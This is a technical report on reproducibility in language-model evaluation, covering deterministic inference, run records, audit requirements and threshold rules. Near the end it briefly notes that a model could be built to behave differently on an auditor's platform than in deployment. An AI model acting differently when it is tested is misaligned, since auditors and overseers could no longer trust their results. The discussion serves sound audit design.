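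The 0.08 percent that differed was a single GSM8K answer from Qwen3-4B, and the final number in that answer stayed the same. The H100's attention kernel caused the difference. ReproFuse replaces only the matrix multiplications and leaves attention, normalisation and sampling to the engine.

This limit matters more for interpretability than for benchmarks. The gap between the top two logits was bit-identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4 percent of token positions, but at only 9.6 percent in comparisons that involved the H100. Two laboratories could therefore get the same text from slightly different activations. The median difference in the logit gap was only 0.000008, so these differences should rarely affect a probe, but a test that requires identical activations would still fail.

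ReproFuse also halves the weight data the GPU reads, because it converts the weights to fp32 inside the kernel. It ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S.

Changing the number of GPUs can also change the rounding, which requires a separate fix. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds numbers in a fixed tree order. For example, it always adds four partial sums as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). The rounding is the same whether four GPUs hold one sum each and combine them in pairs or two GPUs compute one bracket each. The experiments ran with prefix caching and CUDA graphs turned off.

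### What can still change the result

A deterministic setup gives the same results only while its software stays the same. Two builds of the same library version can round differently, as Bal found with PyTorch. An upgrade can also change how a deterministic mode works. In vLLM 0.26.0, the mode turned off vLLM's own kernels for adding up results from several GPUs, but according to the current documentation, it keeps them on with a fixed order. Both designs are batch-invariant, but their results may not be bitwise identical.

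Prefix caching is safe only if the mode supports it. Otherwise the evaluator has to turn it off, or reset the cache to a known state before each task, as Patodiya did with agents. For models compressed to 8-bit floating point, Xin and colleagues warn that some engines choose one scaling factor for the activations of the whole batch, so another user's prompt changes how the software rounds the evaluator's activations. Scaling each token separately, or using fixed factors, avoids this.

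The input can change too. Llama 3.2's chat template normally inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' runs continued past midnight, the date change alone made as many as 37.6 percent of answers differ between GPUs. They fixed the date in all their reported experiments.

TF32 can also remain in use unnoticed after someone turns it off in PyTorch. Cooper and colleagues found that PyTorch's switch does not affect kernels written in Triton, a common language for GPU code. Each multiplication in those kernels needs its own setting.

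### One configuration or several

The main objection to running a model deterministically is that a repeatable score is still only one of many that a competent evaluator could have obtained. In Xin and colleagues' GSM8K results, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.63 percent at every load in SGLang's deterministic mode. With Detent, it scored 93.48 percent with one group of fixed settings and 94.16 percent with another, a difference of nine questions. All three scores are reproducible, and there is no reason to call any of them the model's true score.

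I would accept this objection for claims about a model, but not for every use of a deterministic run.

One fixed configuration is the right choice when the exact output matters. Someone debugging a code change needs to know whether that change altered the output, and any other variation makes this harder to tell. Someone replaying an agent's dangerous action needs to reproduce that specific action rather than a typical one. If two parties dispute what a model produced, either can rerun the request on the same setup and compare the results bit for bit.

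A claim that a model has some ability, or ranks above another model, is meant to hold on other people's software, so the evaluator should test it in several configurations. These should vary what users would plausibly vary, such as the engine, the number format and the type of GPU, and leave out setups with known faults, such as a doubled start token. Reporting every score as well as the range helps, because a range tends to widen as the number of configurations grows.

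Deterministic modes also help when comparing configurations. If each configuration gives exactly the same result every time, any difference between two of them comes from the configuration, so the evaluator doesn't need to rerun each one to measure ordinary variation. The range of results across configurations still doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which needs its own error bar.

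Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting the average answer length and error bars along with the mean accuracy. Averaging runs from one engine can't remove the effect of that engine's default settings, so a claim about a model is stronger if the runs come from at least two engines.

| Purpose | Suitable setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a code change | One machine, deterministic flags and a fixed batch shape | Whether the bits match, and where they first differ |
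| Replaying an agent's run | A deterministic mode on the original GPU type and software, with the cache reset and the tool results saved | Whether the replay matches the original |
| Settling a dispute between laboratories | The same GPU type and software or, failing that, fp32 kernels with a fixed order | Whether the text matches, and how far the logits differ |
| Studying activations or attributions | fp32 with a fixed batch shape, then a repeat in the format the deployed model uses | The finding in both formats |
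| Scoring a benchmark with one greedy run | fp32 or LayerCast | The score, as the result of one configuration |
| Claiming an ability or a ranking | Several sampled runs on at least two engines | The mean with error bars, and the score from each engine |
| Testing a monitor before deployment | The settings and load it will have in use | The verdict flip rate between runs |

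## What to record and what audits should require

Nobody can repeat a deterministic run without knowing its settings, and readers can rarely tell from a published score alone whether a difference between models is real or caused by software. Both are reasons to keep a run record, a list of the software, hardware and settings used to produce a result.

### What papers report today

Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers accepted at five leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. A keyword filter and a language model picked out 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models on their own machines. The team then checked what each paper provided:

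| What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code with a list of the software it needs | 3,860 | 42.8% |
| GitHub code without such a list | 1,778 | 19.7% |
| A deleted or empty GitHub repository | 460 | 5.1% |
| A link to another site, which the team did not inspect | 663 | 7.4% |
| No code, but the text names the inference engine | 820 | 9.1% |
| No code and no named engine | 1,437 | 15.9% |

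Of the papers without code, 36 percent named their engine. About 63 percent of all the GitHub repositories, and about 68 percent of those containing code, specified their software environment.

Even these figures overstate how well papers document their software, because they count software lists without version numbers. If the list contains only the word "vllm", a reader who installs it today gets the current release instead of the one the paper used. The survey gives engine names only for papers without usable code, so the share of all 9,018 papers that name their engine is unknown.

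Reporting is no better for hosted models. Providers often offer both a dated snapshot of a model and a short alias that always points to the newest version. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that 86 percent of mentions of closed models in the papers it examined gave no exact snapshot, and 19 percent of mentions of open-weight models did not give even the parameter count. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes how readers comparing agents find two papers with different scores for the same model name on the same benchmark and can't tell whether the scaffold, the sampling settings, the choice of tasks or the scoring program caused the difference.

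### The fields of a run record

Verma divides the record into what the evaluator tested, the software and hardware, the way the engine ran the model, and the way answers became a score. The following fields cover all four, and most of them also appear in Pape and colleagues' advice for local runs:

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact revision of the weights, and any compression | The same name can later lead to different weights |
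| Tokenizer and chat template | Revision, template hash, and the token IDs of a few complete prompts | An extra start token cost Llama 3.1 8B 8.3 points on GSM8K |
| Test | Dataset revision, question IDs and their order | Two scores may cover different questions, and the order affects caching |
| Engine and libraries | Versions, and a hash of the whole software environment | Upgrades change defaults and kernels |
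| Hardware | GPU type and count, and driver version | Another GPU may add numbers in a different order |
| Number formats | Separate entries for weights, arithmetic and stored keys and values | A "bf16 model" may do some of its arithmetic in fp32 |
| Kernels, batching and caching | Attention library, largest batch, prefix caching, CUDA graphs | Each can change the rounding |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-k, top-p, repetition penalty, seed, stop conditions | The engine's defaults apply wherever the user sets nothing |
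| Answer length | The limit, the median length and the share of answers that reached the limit | Truncated answers look like wrong ones |
| Scoring | Version of the scoring program, and the rule for empty or failed answers | Three scoring rules gave the same answers between 54.6 and 90.4 percent |
| Output | Every answer and verdict | Paired tests and rescoring need them |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing any part of the file changes the code. Verma recommends hashes because names are unreliable. A model repository's "main" version, for example, is whatever its owner uploaded last.

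The length field matters because a truncated run can look like an ordinary result for a weaker model. In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55 percent on GSM8K with a 256-token limit, and only the share of answers that were truncated, 59.2 percent, showed the problem. In a separate run with reasoning mode on, the model scored 8.4 percent under the same limit because it used all its tokens on reasoning and never started its answer. The record should therefore also include the reasoning mode.

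The seed belongs in the record even under greedy decoding because it may control other random steps, but it does not affect rounding. An entry such as "continuous batching" names the engine's scheduling method but does not show which requests shared a batch. To replay a run exactly, Verma would also save the order and arrival times of the requests, the actual batches, the starting contents of the cache, the random state, the choice of experts and a copy of the software environment. An ordinary record lets someone set up the same conditions, but they may still get different text.

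Software should write the record when the run starts, because people forget settings and engines fill in defaults that nobody typed. Verma suggests an automatic check that rejects a run if a required field is empty, if the model revision is a changeable name such as "main", or if the version of the scoring program is missing. This costs almost nothing at run time. (Verma's own book prints an example record but does not release the records of its experiments.)

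Activations take far more storage than text. If the 1,319 answers to GSM8K average 500 tokens, the text takes up about 3 megabytes. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries per token at each layer, so saving them in 16 bits for every generated token would take 5.4 gigabytes for one layer and about 170 gigabytes for all 32. An interpretability researcher can keep all the text and a sample of the activations, and recompute the rest when someone asks for them.

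### A record of a local run

This record and the two after it are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average score on GSM8K, with a tolerance of one point |
| Model | Qwen3-8B, revision 3f9c21…, bf16, not compressed |
| Tokenizer and template | Same revision; template hash 7be0…; reasoning mode off; token IDs of ten prompts saved |
| Test | GSM8K test set, revision d41a…, all 1,319 questions in file order, no worked examples |
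| Software | vLLM 0.11.0, PyTorch 2.8.0, CUDA 12.8; environment hash 90ce… |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100 with 80 GB; driver 570.86.15 |
| Calculation | FlashAttention-3; up to 64 requests per batch; prefix caching off; CUDA graphs on; deterministic mode off |
| Decoding | Temperature 0; repetition penalty 1.0; no top-k or top-p limit; seed 0 |
| Answer length | Limit 1,024 tokens; median 212; 3 answers reached the limit |
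| Scoring | Last number in the answer, exact match, program version 2.1; empty answers count as wrong |
| Result | 1,214 right (92.0%) |
| Rerun control | 1,211 right (91.8%); 10 verdicts lost and 7 gained |
| Saved files | All answers and verdicts from both runs; hash 5a77… |

Readers can use the claim at the top to tell which differences matter. The rerun changed 17 verdicts, or 1.3 percent, which is harmless for an average with a one-point tolerance but would be a problem for someone who needed the same answer to a particular question.

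Some researchers already keep records this detailed. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports each model's identifier, version, serving software and generation settings. Its local model is pinned to an exact revision and runs in an environment verified by hash.

### A record of a hosted model

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average score on GPQA Diamond through this host on these dates |
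| Route | A router fixed to Host A, fallbacks off; host tag checked on all 396 responses |
| Model name | Sent: gpt-oss-120b. Returned: the same name, with no snapshot |
| Time | October 6, 2026, 09:10–10:25 UTC, and October 20, 09:05–10:30 UTC |
| System fingerprint | One code throughout October 6 and a different one throughout October 20 |
| Settings sent | Temperature 1.0; top-p 1.0; reasoning effort high; limit 32,768 tokens |
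| Failed requests | 5 retried, all successful by the third try |
| Answer length | Median 6,100 tokens; 2 answers reached the limit |
| Not disclosed by the host | Engine, GPU, number format, batch size and cache state |
| Result | 141 of 198 right (71.2%), then 138 right (69.7%) |
| Changed verdicts | 12 lost and 9 gained |
| Saved files | Complete responses, including all metadata; hash c12f… |

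A split of 12 losses to 9 gains could easily be chance (p = 0.66 by McNemar's test). But the system fingerprint changed between the two runs, so the evaluator can't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of an update. Two runs on the same day, followed by one run two weeks later, would have given a baseline for ordinary variation. The line for undisclosed settings is worth including because an empty field might only mean that nobody checked.

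Records of hosted-model runs often don't identify the exact model version. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which collected 4,140 responses from 18 models, saved the model name it requested and the time of each call. For aliases such as "gpt-4o", it did not record which snapshot produced each response, so readers have to work this out from the provider's history of the alias. The study ran its open-weight models in Ollama and lists their tags. A tag identifies the model file but not the version of Ollama that ran it, and Ollama's defaults have lowered some models' scores by more than ten points.

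*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) takes a sensible approach to services that change. It lists the exact provider name, reasoning settings and query dates for each model, and treats its saved measurements as the reference for its published numbers. Other researchers can use those measurements to check the analysis and the code to repeat the study on newer models, but they can't confirm that the old service really gave the recorded answers. Pape and colleagues recommend describing a result as time-dependent when the evaluator can pin neither the host nor the model revision.

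### A record of an interpretability result

An interpretability record needs the same fields for software and hardware, plus the choices that turn activations into a finding. For a circuit, these are the settings that Mahale varied, along with the level of detail of the final statement. This record covers a circuit for the "Mary and John" task:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour sits mainly in the late layers of GPT-2 small |
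| Model | GPT-2 small, revision 607a…; original weights, not rewritten by the library |
| Software and hardware | TransformerLens 2.16.1, PyTorch 2.8.0 for Linux; one Nvidia A100 |
| Calculation | fp32 forward and backward passes; TF32 off; 32 prompts per batch, padded to 24 tokens |
| Prompts | 200 prompts; the corrupted versions swap the names; file hash e90b… |
| Search | Edge attribution patching, replacing activations with those from the corrupted prompts |
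| Metric and size | Logit difference; the 200 strongest of 32,491 connections |
| Seeds | 0 to 4, which select the prompts |
| Result | Late layers with all five seeds |
| Rerun control | All 200 connections identical |
| Repeat in bf16 | 188 of 200 connections identical; still late layers |
| Second metric | KL divergence: early layers with four of five seeds |
| Random circuits of the same size | 31% give "late layers" |
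| Failed or empty searches | None |
| Saved files | Scores of all 32,491 connections for every run; hash 18d3… |

The finding held after the rerun and the change of number format, but not after the change of metric. The researcher should therefore report that the location depends on the metric. Without the last few fields, the record would have made the original claim look well supported. Saving the scores of all the connections, not only the 200 strongest, also lets an auditor try a different circuit size without rerunning the model.

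A standard can't fix one or two of these choices and ignore the rest. In Mahale's data, the way of disabling components, combined with the choice of corrupted prompts, explained 78.8 percent of the variation in circuit size, while the evaluation metric explained only 0.7 percent. But the metric had the largest effect on the final conclusion about where in the model the behaviour is located, so a regulator who looked only at the circuits would overlook it.

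Analysts should also record failed searches. Under Mahale's threshold rule, 0.3 percent of the specifications using one metric produced no circuit, compared with 77.9 percent for another. An analyst who reported only the successful searches would hide that difference. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment and kept a dated list of later changes, noting whether each decision was made before or after the affected result was known. Auditors could ask for a list of this kind.

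### Reporting standards in research

Several fields have written reporting rules for studies that use language models. In *Randomness in large language models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting rule for articles and replication packages, the files of data and code that accompany a published study. Their example uses a model to classify the sentiment of company filings and traces how variation in the labels affects the regressions that use them. They conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements. They write that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a proprietary API, and that on a local machine it depends on the complete hardware and software stack.

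*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science, in its appendix. Researchers fill in each item or mark it as not applicable, and if a study uses several models for different purposes, they make separate entries for each. Separate entries matter when one model grades another's answers, because an update to the grader can also change the score.

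For software engineering, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) requires studies to report the model, settings, prompts and time of each run. They must also report the number of runs, the sampling procedure and any stopping rule. The stopping rule matters because someone who repeats a test until the score looks good will report a score that is too high. *SafeLLM4SE* also warns that a hosted model's behaviour can change "even when the same model identifier is used".

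A record is useful only if people agree on what counts as a successful replication. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) counts a replication as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as within two standard deviations of the original mean. It also recommends margins for the spread of the scores, disagreement on individual items, and the results of later regressions.

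The two-standard-deviation margin fails for greedy decoding on one engine because repeated runs can all give the same score, as Qwen3 4B's did on GPQA Diamond. The standard deviation is then zero, and only an identical score would count as a replication. A margin for people using other software also has to include differences between engines, which Pape and colleagues recommend reporting separately from variation between repeated runs.

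### Official standards and legal duties

NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. The draft, AI 800-2, covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations and report results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave the agency researchers' findings on the reliability of agents. Another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared in November and covers uplift, which is how much a system improves what people can do.

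NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for automated evaluations from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results or the adversarial testing of safeguards. It also does not cover agent evaluations specifically, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers to NIST and METR for matters such as scaffolds and test environments. A change of software can matter a great deal in these areas, as the 8.9-point gap in jailbreak rates between engines showed.

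STREAM is a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and outsiders can also use it to score a company's report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found seven criteria that none of the three met. None of the reports gave example questions, full details of elicitation (the prompts, tools and attempts used to bring out a model's best performance), or concrete conditions under which the company would give up its conclusion. Without the elicitation details, an outsider couldn't reproduce the test even with the same engine and GPU.

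The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists reproducibility, along with internal and external validity, as a condition of rigorous model evaluation. A company applying the code still has to decide whether reproducible means the same text, the same verdicts or the same average, and that choice determines how much of the software it has to keep unchanged.

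The EU AI Act imposes a different duty on providers of high-risk systems. Mahale explains that Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the measures that help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the system's role. Neither provision mentions circuits, but Mahale expects companies to offer them as evidence. The NIST draft, the NAAIMES document and STREAM concern evaluations, so they have no rules for reporting circuits.

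Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes how such audits could work. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products, but the proposal would give auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information" and have them keep checking a company's systems and practices. Each audit would also have an assurance level that shows which assumptions a reader must accept to trust it.

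The same idea works for software. What an auditor can check depends on what the company hands over:

| The auditor receives | The auditor can check | The auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The average score | Whether it is above or below the threshold | Everything about how the company got it |
| The run record | Whether the settings make sense and match those in use | The record describes the actual run |
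| Verdicts for each item | The average, the error bars and a paired comparison | The scoring was correct |
| The saved answers | The scoring | The model really gave those answers |
| The weights and software environment | The answers, by rerunning the model | The deployed model is the same one |

### Requirements that rise with the stakes

It would be wasteful to demand everything for every result. These requirements increase with what depends on the answer:

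| Requirement | When it should apply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A run record | Every published result | A few hours to automate |
| A rerun control | Every score, and every finding from activations | A second run, or part of one |
| A second engine or number format | Scores near a safety threshold, and close rankings | At least one more full run |
| Results for each item, kept for the auditor | Every result that supports a release or a regulatory filing | Storage and secure access |
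| A preserved environment | Results that someone may later dispute | Storage, and access to the same GPU type |

A rerun control can use a sample of the test. If an evaluator reruns 300 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions and 9 verdicts change, the flip rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.4 to 5.6 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish ordinary variation from a 20 percent flip rate, and it takes less than a quarter of the compute of a full second run. For agents, the evaluator has to rerun complete tasks.

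The rule for thresholds needs a definition of "near". One option is to call a score *s* on *N* tasks near a threshold *t* if

|*s* − *t*| < 2√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*) + *e*

The square root is the standard error of the score, and *e* is an allowance for the engine. Pape and colleagues' median gap of 3.3 points between the best and worst implementation is a reasonable starting value for *e*. A score of 48 percent would then count as near any threshold within 13 points on a test with 100 tasks, and within 8 points on one with 500. Half of the gaps in their study were larger than the median, so a developer that has measured its own engines should use that measurement instead.

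If two engines put a model on opposite sides of a threshold, the developer should repeat the test on both engines before deciding, and then act on the higher average. Counting the model as having crossed after a single run on each engine would produce many false alarms. A model with a true rate of 45 percent has an 18 percent chance of scoring 50 or more on 100 independent tasks. If either of two runs can trigger the response, the chance rises to 33 percent even when the engines are identical. With five attempts per task on each engine, the chance that either average reaches 50 percent falls to about 3 percent.

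Whether to repeat a run in a second engine or a second number format depends on the suspected cause. A second engine can expose a bad default or a template error, while an fp32 repeat in the same engine shows whether rounding matters. If the evidence comes from circuits, the company should also apply Mahale's acceptance rule (see "Checking attributions and circuits"), with random circuits as a comparison.

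### Cost

Verma points out that recording a setting takes almost no effort, but restricting one can be burdensome. An auditor may reasonably require a company to record its batch sizes and cache settings. Requiring a deterministic mode for every test could multiply the running time, so this requirement makes more sense for replays and disputes.

Preserving the environment is the hardest requirement to meet in the long run, because the GPUs it runs on eventually become hard to rent. The software and weights are easier to keep, since the software fits in one file of a few dozen gigabytes and the weights of a trillion-parameter model take about a terabyte in 8 bits. The company should agree with the auditor on how long the environment has to work, and regularly run a few test prompts in it. After that period, the saved answers are the remaining evidence.

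Small research groups may be unable to pay for a second engine or repeated agent runs. They can still publish the record and the item-level results, and limit their claim to the score the model got in this set-up.

### Confidentiality

A company can't publish every test question about biological weapons, and may want to protect details of its serving software. But it can publish a hash of the full record and of the item-level results when it releases the model, and give the files to the auditor. The auditor then recalculates the hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since publication, but not that they were correct.

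An outsider could work out a short entry, such as a GPU name, by hashing every plausible value and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, the company should add a long random string to the file before hashing it and disclose that string only to the auditor. If even the auditor can't take a copy away, the company can let them rerun a random sample of questions on its premises. The auditor should choose the sample after the company has published the hash, since a company that knew the questions in advance could prepare those answers specially.

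An evaluator testing a model on someone else's servers can't report settings that the host keeps secret. A regulator could require the host to disclose them to the auditor, or at least to announce each change of weights, number format or engine. Pape and colleagues ask providers to return a system fingerprint with every response for the same reason.

### False assurance

A result can be wrong even if the record of how it was produced is complete. If an inference engine adds the start token twice, for example, recording the error doesn't correct the score. Someone also has to compare the settings with those the model's developer recommends and read a sample of the answers, including some that the scoring program marked wrong.

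Selective reporting is harder to detect, because even a complete record of the published run doesn't show whether there were others. The model in the threshold example in "Judging dangerous-capability and safety results" has a 38 percent chance of reaching 50 percent in one run. If a company runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that this score reaches 50 percent is 0.38³, or about 5 percent. Auditors should therefore get a log of every run, including abandoned ones, and the company should name its main configuration before testing begins.

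Agreement between two engines can also mislead, because they may use the same attention library or load the same faulty template. Testing a few very different set-ups is therefore more useful than testing many similar ones. A developer or an attacker could also build a model that behaves differently across platforms, so a good result on an auditor's machine doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in deployment. At least some audit tests should run on the system that serves customers.
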